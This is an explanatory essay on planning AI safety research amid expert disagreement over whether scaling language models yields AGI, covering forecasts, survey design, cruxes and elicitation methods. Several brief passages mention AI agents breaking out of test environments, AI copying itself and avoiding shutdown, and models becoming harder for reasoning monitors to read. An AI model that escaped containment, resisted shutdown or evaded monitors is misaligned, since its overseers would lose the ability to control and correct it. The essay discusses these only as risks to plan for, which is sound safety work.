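# Planning AI safety when experts disagree about whether scaling leads to general intelligence

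## What the experts disagree about, and why it matters for safety planning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Several large companies are trying to build it, chiefly by enlarging and refining language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text across enormous collections of writing. Researchers disagree about whether this approach will lead to AGI. Some expect it to do so within two or three years, while others think it lacks something that no amount of computing power will supply. People who fund or direct AI safety research, which aims to keep such systems under human control and acting as people intend, have to choose projects before the dispute ends. Many of those projects take years to produce results, and some will be of little use if their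 assumptions about how AGI will arrive are wrong.

### AGI and scaling

Experts disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in use in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND. Their own definition is close to the one above but is not limited to cognitive work. Under the cognitive definition, AI that could keep a company's accounts and write its software would count as AGI even if it could not repair the plumbing. Wording can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND study, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

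The definition also concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so AGI exists as soon as one company has a working system in its own data centre. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from wide deployment and visible economic change. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

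Scaling means improving today's kind of model with more computing power ("compute"), more data and more training, plus incremental changes, without a fundamentally new method. Its scientific basis is a set of regularities called scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power law when compute grows. In simplified form:

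L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C the compute, C₀ a constant and α a small positive number. If α is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4%, whether the model is small or large. Developers have relied heavily on this relationship, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

### The case that scaling is enough

The RAND team sort published expert opinion into three camps, which they call scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic skeptics. They don't count how many people hold each view. Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked it. The maximalists expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They argue that the scaling laws have held across many orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They add that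 models have learned law, medicine, programming and mathematics from the same general training.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent holder of this view. He wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), that one or two more years of the same trend would probably produce "Powerful AI". He likens this to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and it is a higher bar than AGI. He points to the previous four years, in which models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September, he was calling the trend a warning sign and a reason to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

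Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives similar dates. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he forecasts human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years. In April, Hassabis had named compute as the biggest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. That fits a belief in scaling but doesn't commit him to it.

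Many who predict the earliest dates also rely on AI taking over AI research and speeding up the development of its successors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moderated a November debate mainly about this feedback loop, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, after which present weaknesses, such as the vast amounts of data models need, would disappear. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that better AI could keep getting large gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. He gave the feedback loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years, compared with Kokotajlo's more than 50%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Neither based his argument on today's methods reaching a limit. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research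 Center, is closer to Kokotajlo. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

The weak step in the scaling argument is the inference from better text prediction to general intelligence. Amodei describes scaling laws as predicting growth in general cognitive capability, but Kaplan and colleagues measured error in predicting text, and Sarma and colleagues judge the link between that error and general intelligence unclear. A model could keep getting better at predicting text without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems. Developers may also run short of training data. By one estimate, they will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear whether AI-written text can fully replace it. Finally, the most confident forecasts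 often come from people whose companies need investors to believe them. The RAND team calls this circular, because the forecasts justify the spending and the spending then looks like evidence for the forecasts.

### The case that new methods are needed

The second camp is much broader. Its members closest to the first camp think deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies all current language models, is sound but needs one or two more ideas to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues date AGI on this view to the mid-2030s or 2040s. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is close to this position. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) describes how he divides the field into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and another age of research from 2026.

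The most skeptical experts think language models are the wrong kind of system for reaching general intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, regards them as a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at a new company, AMI Labs. LeCun wants "world models", which learn the physical regularities of their surroundings and predict the results of actions. His proposed design predicts abstract representations of a scene and does not generate words.

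LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never reach human level, based on a calculation that 杨 (2026) describes in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word-like pieces of text) at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which adds up to around 115 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone as the largest models take from nearly all the public text on the internet.

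The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision largely repeats the moment before, while writers have already condensed their experience into text, and children born blind learn to reason without any visual input. The argument also applies only to text, and a developer could scale up on video. LeCun's other favourite comparison has a related gap. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun observed in Seoul in October that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere, and he acknowledged that language models do well at programming and mathematics. Driving is mostly a physical skill, so LeCun could be right about robots and cars, and scaled language models could still come to do most cognitive work.

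Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to work alongside explicit symbols and rules. His test case this year was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must work out, Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a different software wrapper. It did so by writing a compact symbolic description of each environment. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating". Believers in scaling can also claim the result, since a company that scales language models achieved it first. Which side has the better claim depends on how OpenAI built the system, which Marcus complains outsiders do not know. The definition of scaling is also imprecise, because people can argue for a long time about whether a given change was "incremental".

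Marcus does not accept that Astra is AGI. He questions whether its ability is robust enough to carry over to open-ended real work, where answers can't be checked automatically. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) added the financial objection that models are still unreliable and profits elusive, and that even if the models improve, they may not do so fast enough to justify the trillions investors are putting in. If that funding stopped, the scaling trend would stop too, though this would not prove that scaling fails in principle.

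Some sceptics go further and hold that current systems cannot invent their own replacement because they lack the capacity for creative leaps. Events in 2026 badly weakened this claim. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It would be odd to keep saying that language models cannot contribute a new idea to mathematics. LeCun and Marcus can reply that they expected models to do best in mathematics, because its answers can be checked. The sceptics' case is then narrower than it was two years ago. It rests mainly on the physical world and on messy work without checkable answers, and the proof has little bearing on either.

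Sarma and colleagues suggest that testing models from training runs costing $10 billion or more would settle more of the disagreement, by showing whether the models handle truly unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long chains of steps or remain brittle. That evidence may come soon. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, though that figure covers several models, not a single run.

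### Capability soon, spread later

Economic skeptics may agree with Amodei about what AI will be able to do and still expect ordinary life to change slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is the best-known advocate of treating AI as a "normal technology". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine learning conference in July that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He said this holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

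The best argument for this position is historical. Productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, because owners had to rebuild the factories around it. Regulation, liability and organisational habit slow the adoption of AI in the same way. However, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and AGI might help firms with the kind of reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity. Direct measurements do not settle the question. A trial by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower while the programmers believed they were 20% faster, but the trial used tools from early 2025.

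If AI spreads slowly, people planning labour policy have more time to prepare. Safety planners gain much less time, because a system that can design a weapon or escape its developer's control is dangerous from the day it runs, before any customer has it.

### What surveys of experts have found

Two surveys are often cited in this debate, and they are less comparable than they look. The older one comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Of 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, so the 76%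 may be based on far fewer than 475 people. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not just language models, which makes the pessimism broader. Many respondents also wanted to bring back older techniques, and 61.8% of those who answered thought at least half the methods needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

The society published the report in March 2025, before Astra and the Riemann proof. Although the report is good evidence of what a largely academic community believed then, it is weak evidence of what the same people would say today.

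Forecasting Research's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their strong record on short-term forecasting questions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

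The 2050 date assumes that general intelligence arrives this century, a condition people often drop when they quote it. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and does not pass one half until some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to two separate questions, which may not come from the same person. Even so, the panel's forecast is much later than Amodei's or Hassabis's. The strict definition and the wait for a majority of panellists to agree explain some of the gap, and the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026. But differences of definition can hardly explain all of the gap between three years and twenty-four.

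### Two questions, three futures

The AAAI respondents judged whether scaling would work but gave no date, while the 2026 panellists gave dates without saying which method would succeed. A planner needs both answers, because neither determines the other. Someone can think scaling will work slowly, or that it will fail and its replacement will come quickly. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 because of doubt about runaway feedback, and he does not claim that a new method is necessary. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models lack basic learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

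Three futures are enough to cover both questions. In the early future, scaled current methods reach AGI by 2035. In the middle future, AGI comes by 2050 through any other path. In the late future, it comes after 2050 or never.

| When AGI arrives | By scaling | By a fundamentally new method |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | Early | Middle |
| 2036 to 2050 | Middle | Middle |
| After 2050, or never | Late | Late |

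The middle future covers cases as different as AGI by plain scaling in 2045 and AGI by an unforeseen method in 2031. If a scaled language model invents the new method, the result still belongs in the right-hand column, because the system that reaches AGI would not be today's kind of model.

An expert's place in this table is a poor guide to how worried that expert is. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of their test environments resulted from bad engineering. Marcus, who is also sceptical about scaling, doubts that the world is ready for Astra. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave different odds of runaway feedback, but neither thought the difference was huge, and they agreed that society needs a plan either way.

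The table does affect which safety work will turn out to have been worth doing, as two candidates show. Many language models work through a problem in words before answering, and a monitor can check those words for signs of misbehaviour. Better monitors could be in use next year, and in the early future they would cover the systems that matter, at least for as long as the words remain informative (Marcus notes that Astra already appears harder to monitor than its predecessors). A ten-year programme to train new safety researchers, begun now, would produce its first full cohort in 2036, too late for the early future but well before AGI in 2045. If AGI then came from a design like LeCun's, which does not reason in words, the monitors would have nothing to read and the researchers would be badly needed. If such a design arrived in 2031, the monitors would not work and the researchers would still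 be halfway through their training.

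## Writing the questions and choosing the panel

A planner choosing between better monitors and a training programme needs probabilities for the early, middle and late futures. Asking experts "Will scaling reach AGI?" does not produce them, because an expert who expects a new method to reach AGI in 2032 and one who expects nobody ever to build it can both answer "no". The target question is the one whose answer the planner needs and nobody yet has. It is usable only if it states a date, a threshold and who will judge whether a system has crossed that threshold.

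### Rewriting the AAAI question

The AAAI survey asked how likely scaling was to yield AGI but gave no date, so respondents who expected scaling to succeed in 2070 had to decide for themselves whether that counted. They also answered in words such as "unlikely", which people take to mean different probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) counted anything from 10% to 40% as "unlikely". A planner would put serious money into preparing for AGI to arrive early if the probability were 40%, but perhaps only a little if it were 10%.

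A planner could use this version instead:

> For these questions, AGI exists when at least one AI system can do, without human help, at least 90% of the tasks in mainly non-physical occupations (weighted by wages), at least as well as the median person paid to do them in 2026. What is the probability that AGI exists (a) by the end of 2035 and (b) by the end of 2050? (c) If AGI exists by the end of 2035, what is the probability that the first such system was a scaled version of the methods of 2026? Each January, five named people with no job or shares in an AI developer test systems on a random sample of tasks and decide by majority whether AGI exists. For (c), they read the developer's technical documents and decide whether an engineer in December 2026 would have recognised the design as a larger or better-trained version of one already in use.

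The answers convert directly into the three futures:

early = a × c

middle = b − (a × c)

late = 1 − b

Someone who answers 40%, 70% and 75% gives the early future 30%, the middle future 40% and the late future 30%.

The 90% comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on a 2019 survey that used a threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a stricter reading of "most" than a bare majority. The survey also compared machines with the median human paid to do each task in a fixed year. That comparison is worth copying because the median accountant of 2035 may be doing the job with AI.

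Other definitions would cover different systems. FutureSearch, which tracks how researchers' forecasts change, requires machines to do most cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. An AI that was as good as a lawyer but cost twice as much would meet the wording above but not FutureSearch's definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose, because it requires robotics, which a remote worker doesn't need, but leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

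Testing a draft on a few people catches some of these problems. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do. They first defined a "catastrophic" financial loss as more than $10 billion, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after learning in a pilot that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left "severe" at $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

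It also helps to look for ways a question could resolve wrongly. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the question writers drafted several versions of each question and listed the false positives and false negatives. With the wording above, a false yes would come from a system that passes every sampled task but cannot keep a project going for six months. A false no would come from a company that builds AGI and tells nobody. The ruling on (c) is the least reliable part, because judges without technical documents could only guess, as outsiders must with Astra.

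Planners can usually spot an ambiguous question by reading the reasons experts write beside their numbers. If one expert says 10% because they were thinking of robots and another says 60% because they were thinking of spreadsheets, they have answered different questions. The planner should fix the wording and ask again before treating the gap as a disagreement.

### How wording moves the answers

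Even when questions are clear, the answers can depend on how the organisers phrase them. The dates 2047 and 2116, quoted earlier, both come from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. The 2047 date is based on 1,714 respondents' estimates of when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is based on 774 respondents' estimates of when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than sixty years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports an even chance of full automation within 122 years.

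Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may have pictured only physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

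The same survey found that the format of a question changes the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability by each one, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 34 years away in the fixed-year group and 17 years away in the fixed-probability group. Questions (a) and (b) fix the year, so on this evidence the answers will imply later dates than fixed-probability questions would. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight. With a panel of a dozen, each expert can answer in both formats a week apart, see any contradiction and choose which answer to keep.

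The effect can be enormous for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were first shown example odds for rare events. Experts with more training in statistics may be less suggestible, but they are not necessarily immune.

A survey's margin of error doesn't include this kind of error, because it affects everyone who saw the same wording. A planner can detect it only by varying the wording. If an expert's probability of AGI by 2035 moves from 20% to 40% between question formats, the survey can't support a plan that depends on the difference between 25% and 35%.

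### Conditional questions and cruxes

Question (c) is conditional, because it asks what an expert would believe if AGI had arrived by 2035. Sarma and colleagues want far more forecasts to take this form. They point out that a decision-maker can learn little from an unconditional forecast of 20% about whether any action would change it. A safety funder could ask how likely it is that monitors can still read models' reasoning in 2030 if the large developers agree to keep it readable, and how likely it is without such an agreement. The difference between the answers is an estimate of the agreement's effect.

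A question's condition has to be as precise as its outcome. Saeri and colleagues had their experts rate every risk twice, once under business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They kept the description short because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored people. The experts may have imagined quite different policies as a result, which makes the drop between the two sets of ratings hard to interpret.

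Conditional questions can also locate a crux, a question whose answer would move the disputing parties' views. A good crux combines a real chance of going either way with a large effect on the forecast. One simple measure is the expected size of the change in the forecast, where C is the crux and U the outcome that matters:

expected change = P(C) × |P(U if C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U if not C) − P(U)|

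Suppose an expert assigns a 30% probability to the early future. The proposed crux is whether a scaled language model will, by the end of 2028, complete a month-long project whose results no automatic checker can grade. The expert sees a 50% chance of this, and would move to 45% if it happened and 15% if it didn't, so the expected change in the forecast is 15 points. An event that would move the expert to 90% but has only a 2% chance of happening has an expected change of about 2.4 points. It is a poor crux, even though it would move the forecast by 60 points if it happened.

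The interviewer can also use the arithmetic to catch careless answers. An expert's current probability must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the crux is. Here that average is half of 45% plus half of 15%, which is 30%. When an expert's numbers fail this check, the interviewer should ask which of them the expert wants to change.

McCaslin and colleagues tested a way of finding such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that forecast, and said what the forecast would become if each event happened. The researchers first set the dates of these events at 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those dates didn't suit interviewees who expected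 AGI soon, so the researchers let people choose their own. They wrote 75 questions from the results. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their forecasts, and did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in forty tries). The comparison favors the interviews, because nobody had chosen the platform questions for what they revealed about extinction. It also uses forecasts from only eight people, who made some of them in a minute or less. Even the best interview question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.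 The study supports using the interviews, but it does not show that they will find a decisive question. The interviews are also laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing up only one or two questions from each.

Finding a question that moves both sides is harder still. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", a structured attempt by opponents to work out why they disagree. The 22 participants were 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments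 they had heard.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. Both also thought that AI would probably outdo humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 (90% among the sceptics, 88% among the concerned). One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were not strong cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

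A panel on scaling may do somewhat better, because much of its dispute is about what particular systems will be able to do in the next few years. But a planner should not count on agreement. The institute points out that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would settle much, or they would already disagree less. A planner can easily spot a failed crux in advance, because both sides accept the question but neither side's conditional answers differ much from its current forecast.

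### Who should sit on the panel

Organisers can recruit people who know AI or people with a record of good forecasts. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that domain experts in earlier long-range studies often gave extreme outcomes significantly higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

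The choice of panel seems to matter less for forecasts of the pace of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the standing panel that later produced the 2050 median for AGI. Its experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed little as groups. Yet disagreement between individual forecasters made up 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Adding an economist for balance may therefore not add a different view.

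It is better to recruit experts by their position on the question itself. McCaslin and colleagues aimed to fill four groups, one for each combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of risk. They found their experts through their funders and their own networks, but 13 of the 21 still put the probability of extinction above 10%, so they added three sceptical superforecasters to balance the panel. For scaling, a planner would want people who expect AGI soon from current methods, soon from new methods, late from either, and never, and could see which of these groups were empty before anyone answered a question.

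Who is on a panel can determine its result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) breaks down the 170 respondents to an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of these, 72 were attending a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the groups from AGI conferences gave the shortest timelines. People who attend these conferences have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on.

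Self-selection has a similar effect in surveys that look more neutral. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Saeri and colleagues got 163 completed surveys from the 826 people they invited through the two recruitment channels they could track. Others volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than those who don't. Geography matters too. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. In the 272-person study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. A planner with a small panel can ask everyone who declines for just one number, their answer to (a), and check whether those answers differ from the panel's.

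Experts on different sides of the question have financial interests in it. Amodei and LeCun both have companies to promote, and safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is real. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for LEAP under its programme on risks from advanced AI. It also funded the conditional-trees study and the adversarial collaboration. Banning everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who know how the largest models work. A more practical approach is to have panellists declare their interests, then calculate the combined forecast with and without those who stand to gain. Readers need to know if the probability of the early future falls by half when company employees are excluded.

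Panellists' social ties are harder to detect than their shareholdings. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism movement referred the concerned experts to the adversarial collaboration. For both groups in that project, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Experts who take their cue from one another don't give independent forecasts, so ten of them may provide only as much information as two or three. Organisers can ask each panellist which people and publications most influenced their forecast, and treat frequently repeated names as a sign that the panel has fewer independent views than members.

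### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

After choosing the panel, the organisers must decide how much its members will learn about each other's answers. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary and revise their answers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which brings experts together to agree on a single probability distribution. In IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, experts answer privately, talk with each other and then answer privately again.

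| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Experts read a common briefing | Experts practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests and evidence | Experts read a common briefing and clear up the wording |
| First answers | Private, with written reasons | Private: minimum and maximum, median, quartiles | Private: lowest and highest plausible values, best guess |
| Feedback | Anonymous summary of numbers and reasons | Facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows them all | Facilitator shows all the answers, usually under code names |
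| Discussion | Usually in writing, through the facilitator | In a meeting | In a meeting or online, to share evidence and settle meanings |
| Final answer | Private revisions over further rounds | One distribution that the group agrees on | One private revision, which the analyst then averages |

Anonymity is Delphi's main strength on a topic with famous participants, because a doctoral student can contradict a Turing Award winner without knowing it. Delphi's usual failure is that people drift towards the middle because they are tired or don't want to stand out. The organisers can detect this by reading the reasons participants give for their answers. If the numbers converge from round to round but nobody cites new evidence, the agreement means little.

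The study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest recent example in AI. It ran from September to November 2025 and included people from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. For dangerous AI capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic mitigations.

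These figures record how concerned specialists are, and planners should not use them as frequencies. A $100 billion loss is far easier to reach than a million deaths, so an expert thinking of money will give a higher number than one thinking of lives. The study did not cover which mitigations would work, so planners cannot use it to rank safety investments. In later rounds, the survey software filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. If those who left were mostly far from the median, the panel would seem to converge even if nobody had changed an opinion. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether this happened.

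The researchers counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and over 60% lay exactly on it. They set no consensus rule for the probabilities of harm, because it would have discarded the experts' uncertainty. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration to resolve disagreements that remained after the Delphi process, but the 2023 attempt gives little reason for optimism.

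When experts disagree, a SHELF facilitator asks the group what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal opinion. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two mathematical ways of combining experts' judgements during preparations for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was a single exercise in a medical field with established tests and observable results. A panel split over scaling has less common ground, and its members may assume the impartial observer would agree with whoever speaks most confidently. The organisers should compare the final distribution with the first private answers. If it matches one senior person's initial answer, they have probably elicited that person's opinion rather than the group's. Williams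 and colleagues also note that a group may be able to agree only on two separate distributions, one for each hypothesis. For scaling, two distributions would reflect the panel's views more honestly than a forced compromise.

IDEA suits a divided panel better, because discussion can remove misunderstandings without requiring anyone to agree. It also gives the planner a separate forecast from each expert, which the planner needs to score experts on seed questions with known answers. It can fail when people use the second round to copy the average. A few will always move towards the average for good reasons, so the organisers should ask everyone who does so what changed their mind.

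### When the panel is its own judge

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can follow them for years. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Since June 2025 they have answered monthly questionnaires, which take a median of 44 minutes to complete. When forecasting a quantity, they give a median and the values they think it has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. They also write down their reasons.

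Many of LEAP's questions have an official answer, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2030, but a question about the general pace of AI progress does not. Murphy and colleagues used the panel's own later opinion as the answer. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. This gives the organisers something to score and discourages people from simply advertising their own views.

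It also misled the organisers. The first version of their white paper said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but the panellists had predicted a share of votes. After readers pointed this out on an online forum in November 2025, the team corrected the wording to say the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". At least one panellist later admitted misreading the question too.

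An expert's forecast of how many panel members will report rapid progress doesn't show how likely the expert thinks rapid progress is. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 10% would report it even if it didn't. The expert should then expect an average vote share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects 24% of the panel to be easily impressed and report it anyway, would give the same answer.

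The panel's 2050 median for AGI relies on the same device. Someone who expects colleagues to deny for a decade that AGI exists will give a later date for that reason alone. The rewritten target question has the same weakness in a milder form, because an expert may doubt that the five judges will rule correctly. The remedy in both cases is to ask each expert both how likely AGI is to exist and how likely the judges are to say it does. The planner uses the first answer for planning and the second for scoring. The size of the gap between them shows how much the expert distrusts the judges.

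### Language models as stand-in panellists

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tested whether language models could replace the experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five expert personas. Each persona received the evidence and produced an estimate with reasons. In the full procedure, a model acting as mediator then circulated an anonymous summary for the next round.

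To check accuracy against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used three published tests of how well AI agents perform cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and had personas estimate it from the rest in a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, against 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the tests, the models had too little information to estimate well from the scores alone, and the correlation turned negative on two of the three tests.

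The models were much worse at stating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts, the models differed most from the humans on open-ended counts and long-range extrapolations, and the target question about AGI is a long-range extrapolation. Newer models may do better, but no one can yet check their forecasts for 2050. Five personas of one model also share the same training, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among five people from the same department. The company that made the model also has an interest in the answer. A planner who still wants to use a panel of personas should repeat the exercise with a model from another company. If the forecast changes more between companies than between personas, the personas have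 added very little variety.

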